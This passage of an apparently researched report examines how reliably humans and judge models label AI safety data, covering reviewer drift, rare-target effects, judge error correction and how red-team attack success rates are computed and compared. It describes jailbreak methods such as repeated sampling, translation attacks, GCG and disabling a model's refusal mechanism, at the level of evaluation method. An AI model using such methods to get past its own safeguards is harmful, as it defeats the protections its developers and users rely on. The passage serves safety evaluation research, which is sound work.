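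The NeurIPS experiments come closer, since the committees judged completed papers. But a decision to accept a paper depends on several questions, including whether the result is correct and whether anyone will care. Most of the 2021 disputes don't seem to have been about correctness. The chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers on that ground, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These counts leave out any flaws that neither committee noticed.

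The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues answered a narrower question, whether a given criticism of a published paper was correct. None of these studies had two people independently judge whether a finished AI safety finding was sound.

The closest thing to a safety judgement in the NeurIPS data is the ethics flag, which reviewers could use to send a paper to specialist ethics reviewers. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The committees agreed on 96% of papers, with a kappa of 0.11 and a positive agreement of 13%. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about what they were supposed to flag.

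If every flag was justified, the capture–recapture formula gives an estimate of about 23 × 22 / 3 = 169 papers that deserved one, of which the committees together missed about three quarters. False alarms inflate that estimate, so before relying on it, somebody would have to read the 42 flagged papers and decide which ones raised a real concern. Those decisions would also need a second reader.

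## How one reviewer's standards change over time

Reviewer drift is a gradual change in how a reviewer applies the same written criteria, so one person can judge the same item differently in March and in June. Suppose a red-team guide counts a reply as harmful if it gives "meaningful help" with a crime. A reviewer may start by flagging any reply that names a useful tool and, 2,000 replies later, flag only those with full instructions. The reviewer may not notice the change.

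Fatigue also affects judgements, but its effect should wear off after a rest. Learning makes a reviewer's judgements more accurate, whereas drift can make them less accurate. A team that deliberately changes its criteria knows when it did so and can judge the earlier items again.

The labels alone rarely show whether a reviewer's standards have changed. In the screening study by Edwards and colleagues, one reviewer missed a much larger share of the trials in one set of records than in the others, but that set may have been harder. To measure drift, researchers need either an answer key or judgments of the same material at two times.

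### Observers who thought nobody was checking

Around 1970, psychologists who studied families trained observers to record behaviour, confirmed that they were accurate and then let them collect data alone. In *Reliability assessment of observation data*, Reid (1970) secretly checked observers who believed that nobody could check them, and found that all of them had become less accurate. Taplin and Reid (1973), who ran a similar experiment, report in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* that these observers' agreement with the correct coding had dropped by an average of 25 percentage points since the end of training.

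Taplin and Reid paid 18 students to watch five-minute segments of a videotape of mothers and children and record what people did, using a list of codes. Two experimenters had already made an answer key by coding the segments, replaying the tape until they agreed. Students trained until they matched at least 70% of the key on two days in a row, then coded new segments alone. The experimenters told six students that nobody would check this work, six that someone would later check a random 20% of it, and six that there would be announced spot checks.

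Average agreement with the key fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% in the next session, and stayed between 57% and 71% in the six sessions after that. It fell in all three groups, so the prospect of a random check didn't prevent the drop. The spot-check group did better on the days of the announced checks than just before and after them, so a team that measures reliability only in announced sessions will probably overestimate it.

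Other causes may account for part of the drop. Training ended as soon as a student had two good days, so the final training scores probably included some luck. Students also matched the key less well on segments with more varied behaviour, and they all saw the segments in the same order, so the later segments could have been harder. But these causes wouldn't explain why the spot-check group improved on the days of its checks while the other groups showed no significant change.

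Taplin and Reid called the effect "observer drift", although the drop was abrupt and performance was fairly stable afterwards. This looks more like observers relaxing after a test than gradually changing their standards.

Studies over longer periods have had mixed results. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, 315 practitioners learned to rate how well children were functioning. Their total scores had an average correlation of 0.990 with the correct scores at first, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years, when 193 of them took the test again. This is reassuring, but the correlation wouldn't change if a rater became uniformly stricter, and the practitioners knew they were being tested. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* also reports almost no drift over nine months, but it cites a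 study by Cobb and colleagues that found drift in observations of athletes' behaviour after one week and again after four.

### Two effects of rarity

A reviewer's standards can also shift in response to the material. Safety reviewers often look for something rare, and psychologists have found that rarity can make people either stricter or looser.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched images somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar increase, from 10% to 31%, when people looked for tools among other objects. But a group that could correct its previous answer missed only 10% of the rare tools. Many of the misses were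 evidently slips by people who had seen the tool but answered "absent" too quickly. Such slips don't explain every case, because Chen and Howe (2016) point out in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the chance to correct an answer did not help in more difficult searches.

Professionals also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with known answers, half showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The laboratory session also differed in other ways, and the radiologists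 knew it was an experiment, but Evans and colleagues argued that they should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic.

One type of target can be rare even when targets in general are common. Players of a baggage-screening game found 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A safety reviewer who often sees harmful replies might similarly miss a type that almost never occurs.

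The opposite effect appears when people sort items one at a time. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The effect persisted in further experiments in which the researchers warned participants about the change, told them to be consistent or paid them for consistency. In the experiment closest to safety review, participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

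*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback can determine which effect occurs. Participants judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Those told after each answer whether they were right became stricter about what they called blue, while those without feedback became looser. The researchers suggested that people without feedback notice only how often they answer "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more, while people with feedback notice that their mistakes are increasingly false alarms and so answer "yes" less.

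Safety reviewers seldom find out whether a label was right, so this result suggests they would become looser. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, and people still missed rare tools more often. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People became stricter when targets were rare, and the shift was larger if they had feedback after every trial. The average shift is probably exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

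A reviewer reading transcripts must both search for worrying passages and judge whether each is bad enough to flag. Someone who reviews a mostly harmless model might therefore miss some clear harm and also flag more trivial cases. The number of flags could then stay about the same while the flagged cases became less serious on average.

### When a stricter reviewer makes a model look safer

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect a reviewer's flags. Discriminability, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell harmful items from harmless ones. The threshold is how harmful an item must seem before the reviewer flags it.

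Suppose each transcript gives the reviewer an impression of harmfulness, which is a number. For harmless transcripts, these numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful ones, the curve has the same width but a mean of 2, so d′ is 2. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then:

hit rate = 1 − Φ(threshold − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(threshold)

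The hit rate is the reviewer's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful, and the reviewer's threshold drifts from 1.0 to 1.5.

| | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged (of 50) | 42 (84%) | 35 (69%) |
| Harmless transcripts flagged (of 950) | 151 (16%) | 63 (7%) |
| All flags | 193 | 98 |
| Reported harmful rate | 19.3% | 9.8% |

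The reported rate falls by half although the model hasn't changed. The reviewer now misses 15 harmful transcripts instead of 8, yet anyone comparing reports from before and after the drift would conclude that the model had become much safer. The later reported rate is closer to the true rate of 5%, but only because the reviewer raises fewer false alarms.

A drift this large might be noticed. At the original threshold of 1.0, the reviewer would flag about 159 of 1,000 transcripts even if none were harmful, so a safer model alone couldn't reduce the count to 98. Smaller drifts are harder to recognise. If the threshold rises only to 1.1, the reviewer flags about 170 transcripts, which is also what the original threshold would produce if the share of harmful transcripts had fallen by about two thirds, from 5% to 1.6%.

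With an answer key, the calculation also works in reverse, where z converts a rate into its position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −z(false alarm rate)

In the mammography study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Together with the miss rates, this gives a threshold of about 0.84 and a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic, compared with 0.61 and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists therefore seem to have been both stricter and less able to recognise cancer in the clinic. These figures are rough because they pool several people, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues found no significant average change in discriminability across the studies they combined.

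### Colleagues who drift together

Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out drift. Suppose a second reviewer has the same discriminability as the first, the two make independent errors, and both move from a threshold of 1.0 to 1.5. They agree on 73% of transcripts before the change and 86% after, and kappa rises from 0.14 to 0.21. Both measures rise because the reviewers have fewer false alarms to disagree about, even though each now misses almost twice as many harmful transcripts.

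Experiments with observers suggest how such a shared standard could arise. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973), two assessors used slightly different versions of the coding rules to check the same observers. Observers who knew which assessor would check them moved towards that assessor's version. In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, observers worked in pairs, and partners agreed with each other more than with the correct coding. This doesn't prove they drifted, because they could have shared the same misunderstandings from the start.

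Safety reviewers who regularly discuss borderline cases may develop unwritten rules in the same way. The discussions make their labels more consistent, but a newcomer with only the written guide might label the same transcripts differently.

### How to detect drift

The most direct way to check whether a reviewer's standards have changed is to mix old items into the current batch, without telling the reviewer, and compare the new labels with the original ones. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If 14 of 100 labels change, seven each way, the reviewer is inconsistent but hasn't become stricter or looser. If 12 of the 14 change from "harmful" to "harmless", the reviewer has probably become stricter about what counts as harmful, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

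Re-rating can't show which label is right, so it doesn't distinguish drift from learning. It also fails if reviewers remember their earlier answers, which is more likely with a striking transcript than with a routine one.

Planted items with known answers show whether the reviewer has become less accurate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice that many countries require at airports. Software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could audit radiologists with planted mammograms.

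With only a few planted items, a team can detect only large changes. For example, if a reviewer's sensitivity falls from 84% to 69% and the team plants 50 harmful transcripts before the fall and 50 after it, a standard significance test would miss the change more than half the time. The planted items must also look like ordinary work, or the team will measure how reviewers behave when they know someone is checking.

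Planting test items can change how people review. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained the letter, with feedback after each one, improved detection in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. If a safety team always plants the same kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), its reviewers may get better at spotting that kind but not others. Their score on the planted items would overstate their overall sensitivity.

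Planted items don't seem to be a good substitute for a second reader either. Chen and Howe compared pairs of searchers, whose disagreements went to a third person, with single searchers who worked alone. The single searchers received enough planted targets to raise the share of targets from 4% to 44%. This made them more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that it made them better at telling targets from non-targets. Each experiment was small, with only seven pairs of initial searchers.

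A fresh rater can detect drift that a whole team shares. The rater should learn the criteria from the written guide, not from the current reviewers, and then judge a mix of early and recent items without seeing the existing labels. If the fresh rater agrees with the early labels more than with the recent ones, the team has probably drifted. Comparing both periods matters because a newcomer may disagree with experienced reviewers only because of inexperience.

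One extra rater and a few items can be enough to detect drift. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, every examiner had passed a strict calibration test before coding the videos. Another examiner later coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the existing codes, and the comparison showed that the person who coded brushing movements had drifted.

Plotting each reviewer's flag rate over time can reveal drift without extra reviewing, but the rate also changes if the model or the prompts change. The plot is most informative when several reviewers receive random shares of the same material, because a change in the material should then affect all of them. If one reviewer's rate moves away from the others, that suggests drift, but drift shared by all the reviewers would look like a change in the model. Rates from small batches are also noisy. A reviewer who flags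 19 of 100 transcripts on average will often flag 15 or 23 by chance.

Teams can also keep drift from distorting a comparison between models. If reviewers read transcripts from an old and a new model in random order, without knowing which model produced them, drift affects both models' ratings about equally. If they read all the old model's transcripts in spring and all the new model's in autumn, they can't tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the models or from a change in their own standards.

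### Changes to judge models and to the criteria

A judge model doesn't get tired or bored, but changing the model, its prompt or its cutoff changes the standard for every item at once. If the research team uses a judge through a company's online service, the company can change the standard by replacing the model, without the team's involvement.

A team can measure the effect of a new judge more easily than human drift, because it can run the old and new judges on the same saved outputs. Suppose the old judge flagged 12% of last year's outputs and the new judge flags 8% of this year's. If the new judge also flags only 8% of last year's outputs, the drop is not evidence that the model has become safer. The comparison doesn't show which judge is more accurate. It requires the saved outputs and either the old labels or access to the old judge, so a report should state the judge's exact version,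 prompt, settings and cutoff.

People also revise the criteria themselves while they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine software practitioners tested a tool for building automated checks of model outputs. The practitioners gave a thumbs up or down to outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model asked to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of it was.

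The researchers called this "criteria drift". It differs from reviewer drift because the practitioners were still working out their criteria, and many of the revisions were probably improvements. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but couldn't settle those criteria until they had seen some outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Another twice graded an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

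The sessions lasted little more than an hour, but Shankar and colleagues doubted that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the practitioners were adapting them to the model's behaviour and a new model would behave differently. They compared this to courts, which never completely settle a legal standard because new cases keep arriving.

Safety reviewers face the same difficulty when a new model misbehaves in a way that their guide doesn't cover. Leaving the guide unchanged would keep the labels consistent but could miss a new kind of harm. Revising it halfway through would mean judging the early and late transcripts by different rules. Reviewers can avoid this by reading a trial sample, revising the guide, and then judging everything, including the trial sample, by the final version. If a new kind of harm appears later, they need to recheck the transcripts they have already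 passed, because nobody was looking for that harm the first time.

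## Judging red-team results

Red-team reports usually give an attack success rate but few details of the judgements that produced it, some of which come before anyone labels an output.

### From an attempt to a success rate

*What Counts as Attack Success?* shows how evaluators can reach opposite verdicts on the same output. In its example, a red team asks a model for a fake news story, and the model replies with an absurd headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true.

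Before there is an output to judge, someone has to choose the prompt and decide that a model would be wrong to comply with it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the prompts had counted as successful attacks without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying with the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be harmless in two.

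The team must also define harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* distinguishes between complying with an instruction and producing something that could cause harm. The Tesla headline arguably complies but couldn't cause harm. The paper's annotator used a written rule that depended on the request. For weapons or hacking, giving steps counted as a success even if they wouldn't work, but fake news had to be capable of doing harm. Of the 76 papers in the review, only five developed their own definition and 23 gave none.

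A person or a program then applies the definition to each output. A program that only looks for refusal phrases would label the Tesla headline a success, because the headline contains none. If a judge model gives a score instead of a yes or no, the team must choose a cutoff. With one judge that scored outputs from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

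Finally, the team adds up the labels. An attack success rate is often the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, not the share of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a model never produces harmful output but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, 90 attempts per request would also give a measured attack success rate of about 60%.

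### How far people agree on harm

Anthropic measured how well reviewers agreed on attack success for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Reviewers looked again at 1,000 attacks on two models and rated, on a five-point scale, how well each attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". The researchers described the agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, as poor to fair. Slightly different ratings counted as full disagreements, which lowered the score, but the vagueness of "something bad" probably contributed too.

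Reviewers agree more on narrower questions. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators labelled 720 English replies. They always agreed on whether the model had refused, but disagreed about harmfulness for 32 replies (4.4%) and helpfulness for 69 (9.6%). In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), annotators who sorted national-security harms by type had a kappa of only 0.57.

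Agreement can also depend on which model people are judging. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of replies from four models. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. Alpha falls when nearly all of a model's replies are harmless, for the same reason that kappa does, so Claude's lower alpha doesn't necessarily mean that its replies were harder to judge. Raters most often disagreed about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, which shouldn't affect an attack success rate.

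### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts don't necessarily agree more than other people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

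The pooled ICC for a single rater was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of 0.53. Single-rater ICCs were lower for the two factors closest to red teaming, at 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for likelihood of harm. These figures may be low partly because the replies were similar in quality, which lowers an ICC even when raters' scores are close. A typical score was about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average.

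Disagreement was greatest on the riskiest subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The 0.14-point gap between the suicide and ADHD replies is probably real but modest (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

The consistent differences between the psychiatrists matter more. Expert A gave replies an average score of 3.8 for making the model's limits clear, while Expert C gave an average of 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. C explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the model was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

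If a developer had hired only one of these experts and treated a score of 3 as a pass, practically every reply would have passed with A, and at least 92% would have failed with C. The developer could have reported either result as "expert evaluation", and readers could not have told from the scores that another psychiatrist would have reached the opposite conclusion.

More raters wouldn't fully solve this. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take 11 psychiatrists for their average score to reach an ICC of 0.80, and that score would still depend on how many of them thought like A and how many like C. Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from different clinical philosophies, so further training couldn't remove it. That seems too pessimistic for this factor, because a rule could specify whether a reminder is necessary. Such a rule would probably make the scores agree,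 but whoever chose it would largely decide how many replies passed.

The study has only three raters, and none rated a reply twice, so it can't show how consistent each one was. The paper's methods section gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but its results section treats high harm scores as more harm. Rater C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, so it's unclear whether C thought the replies were the most harmful or the least.

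### How accurate judge models are

Red teams often use programs to label outputs because there are too many for people to read. *What Counts as Attack Success?* compared several evaluators with its annotator's labels for 1,040 outputs from two Llama models. The annotator counted 48 (4.6%) as successes.

| Evaluator | Successes missed (of 48) | Other outputs flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
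| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Of the four, OpenAI Moderation came closest to the annotator's success rate, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. It flagged 58 outputs, only 13 of which the annotator had counted as successes. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are right.

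Scoring methods can disagree widely about the same attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. A search for refusal phrases put the attacks' success rate at 96.0%, while a judge model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were put it at 2.7%. For one of the three target models, the researchers read the 50 outputs selected for scoring and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The refusal search was plainly wrong to count those as successes. The judge model may also have made mistakes, and nobody checked its scores against human labels.

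*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, a program that automatically attacks a model and scores its replies, mostly with simple rules. The paper compares Garak's own evaluators with a judge model on the same outputs. The two disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

Erez and colleagues estimated that Garak's evaluators were right 72% of the time in the 22 unstable categories and the judge model 89% of the time. Their answer key came from another AI model, which matched one author's labels on 93% of 200 outputs. Any mistakes that the two models share would make the judge look better than it is. In one category, Garak's evaluator matched the key only 2% of the time. Reversing its labels would raise that to 98%, so the evaluator and the key were probably measuring different things.

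In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from five attacks on four models. An automatic judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. Some did no better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's replies to unmodified requests and 58% on another's.

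These near-chance results apply to difficult outputs, not to red-team outputs in general. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only outputs that a judge had already flagged, which excludes most of the obvious refusals. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 outputs. But the difficult remainder largely determines the attack success rate. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, and not every judge uses that standard.

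A judge can be right about most of the outputs it flags (high precision) and still miss most of the harmful ones (low sensitivity). A dedicated safety classifier had 84% precision and 97% sensitivity on 596 outputs that people had labelled to validate the HarmBench classifier. Three general-purpose models acting as judges had 81% to 94% precision, but only 6% to 65% sensitivity. The judge with 6% sensitivity would have made the models being tested look far safer than they were.

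A judge can also agree closely with human reviewers. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people independently labelled a sample of outputs without knowing the model, the test condition or the judge's verdict. On the 97 outputs with a stored verdict, the judge matched their consensus 94.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. All five of its errors were false alarms. This supports using that judge in that study, but Schwinn and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume it would do as well on other models and attacks.

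### Correcting for a fallible judge

If a team knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. To derive it, first group the terms in the formula for the reported rate that contain the true rate:

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate then gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

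Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 reports an attack success rate of 30%. The true rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 143 are harmful and the judge flags 129 of them. It also flags 171 of the 857 harmless ones, so more than half of its 300 flags are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when a judge's errors make the measured rate too high and when they make it too low. The errors cancel out when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For this judge that rate is 67%, and the judge will overstate any lower true rate. For a judge that misses a lot of harm but rarely raises false alarms, the errors cancel out at a lower rate, so it can understate even fairly low rates.

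The number of human labels limits how precise the correction can be. If the team estimated the judge's sensitivity from 100 harmful outputs and its specificity from 100 harmless ones, the method of Lee and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24% for the true rate. Having the judge score a million more outputs would barely narrow this interval. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more harmless outputs would help more than labelling more harmful ones.

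A poor judge makes the correction unstable. If a judge is right 57% of the time on a balanced set, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.14. The correction subtracts 1 from that sum and divides by the result, 0.14, which makes any error in the numerator about seven times larger. The formula can also give an impossible rate. If the judge in the example had reported 15%, the corrected rate would be −7%, a sign that its true specificity on these outputs was higher than 0.8 or that the sample was too small.

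Schwinn and colleagues used a simpler correction and multiplied each reported rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. But multiplying by precision removes only the false alarms. To account for missed harm as well, a team needs the sensitivity:

true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity

Schwinn and colleagues couldn't estimate sensitivity because nobody had labelled the outputs that the first judge passed as safe. Their corrected rates could therefore be too low.

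Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the right labels or have a rule for settling disputes. If Expert C alone supplied the labels, the correction would estimate only how often C would object to a reply.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, its errors shrink the difference between them but don't reverse it:

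reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models' attack success rates would appear as 7. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, a difference can appear where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two models truly succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. The sensitivities and specificities below follow from their figures, and the last row shows the result of correcting both success rates with the judge's average sensitivity and specificity.

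| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |
| Rate after a shared correction | 38% | 62% |

The correction widens the false difference from 14 points to 23. Correcting each model with its own error rates would give 50% for both.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the annotator counted 22 successes out of 520 for Llama-2 (4.2%) and 26 out of 520 for Llama-3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 but only 10 of the 26, mostly because it missed fake news and similar misinformation by Llama-3. It also raised six false alarms, all for Llama-2, so it reported success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. Correcting both rates with the classifier's overall error rates would give 6.9% and 2.4%, making Llama-3 look even safer by comparison. The counts are small, and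 the reported gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but a report with only the classifier's results could still have ranked the models in the wrong order.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger reversal outside red teaming. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another on biology questions, but it was 12.7 points behind according to a judge's raw labels. Applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately avoided this mistake but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

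Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between models as a warning sign, but notes that a small difference doesn't prove a shared correction is safe. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the value is 0.60 for both models, so this comparison would not reveal the problem. A report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

### When success rates can't be compared

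Even a perfect judge can't make two rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. They argue that a comparison requires quantities that are worth comparing and accurate measurements of them.

In one published comparison, a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method, GCG, on 31%. The newer method had 392 outputs per request to choose from, and GCG had one. If a single output has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The newer method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two success rates.

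Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 the same harmful questions 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, although with a different judge. A new jailbreak should therefore have to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

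Counting the best of many attempts can be reasonable, because real attackers can try again and a model that refuses once may comply on the fiftieth attempt. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts, which lets readers compare two methods at one, ten or a hundred attempts.

Some comparisons hold whichever judge is used. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, all eight evaluators rated disabling a model's refusal mechanism as more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Differences in judging can easily reverse a gap of two or three points but are unlikely to reverse one that large.

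Better labelling can fix some of these problems. More labellers reduce random error, a clearer criterion reduces misunderstandings, and separate human labels for each model show how the judge's errors differ between models. But more labelling cannot fix a test that uses harmless prompts or compares one attempt with 392. It also won't help if the labellers lack the necessary knowledge. The annotator for *What Counts as Attack Success?* noted that someone who can check computer code may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history is false.

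### What a red-team report should disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. To let readers assess the labels, a report should include:

- the prompts, their source, and who checked that complying with them would be harmful
- the number of attempts per prompt, the model's sampling settings, the rule for stopping, and how the team chose among several outputs
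- the written definition of success, including whether compliance is enough or the output must be capable of causing harm
- how many people labelled each output, their relevant expertise, whether they knew which model or attack they were judging, how often they agreed for each model, and how they settled disputes
- the judge's exact version, prompt and cutoff
- how many human labels the team used to test the judge, and whether those outputs were a random sample or only ones that a judge had flagged
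- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and attack, with confidence intervals
- the counts behind each rate, whether they refer to requests or attempts, and the rate before and after any correction

Saving every output and label is just as important, because it lets another team apply a different definition or judge without repeating the attacks. If a report leaves out most of this information, its success rate is hard to interpret, but its individual examples may still be valuable. A single output with working attack instructions proves that the model can produce them, if someone qualified has checked that they work.

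## Checking the claims in model cards and risk reports

A claim in a model card or risk report usually summarises many separate judgements, any of which can be wrong. Suppose a developer writes that its model gives no meaningful help with making nerve agents, because 20 chemists who used it did no better on a written test than 20 who used only a search engine. A second reviewer can check each of the four parts of that claim.

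| Part | In the example | What a second reviewer can do | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result | Each chemist's grade | Regrade some of the tests without seeing the first grades | The tests and the grading guide |
| Transcription | The averages in the model card | Recalculate them and look for missing people | The full list of grades |
| Interpretation | "No meaningful help" | Ask whether 40 chemists were enough to reveal a difference, and whether a written test is a good guide to laboratory work | Details of the test and knowledge of chemistry |
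| Verdict | "The risk is low" | Reach a separate judgement from all the evidence | All of the above, plus evidence from elsewhere |

Reviewers can check a transcription against the list of grades, but they have no answer key for the verdict. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR found problems in the first three parts but accepted the verdict every time.

### The 2025 pilot and the March 2026 review

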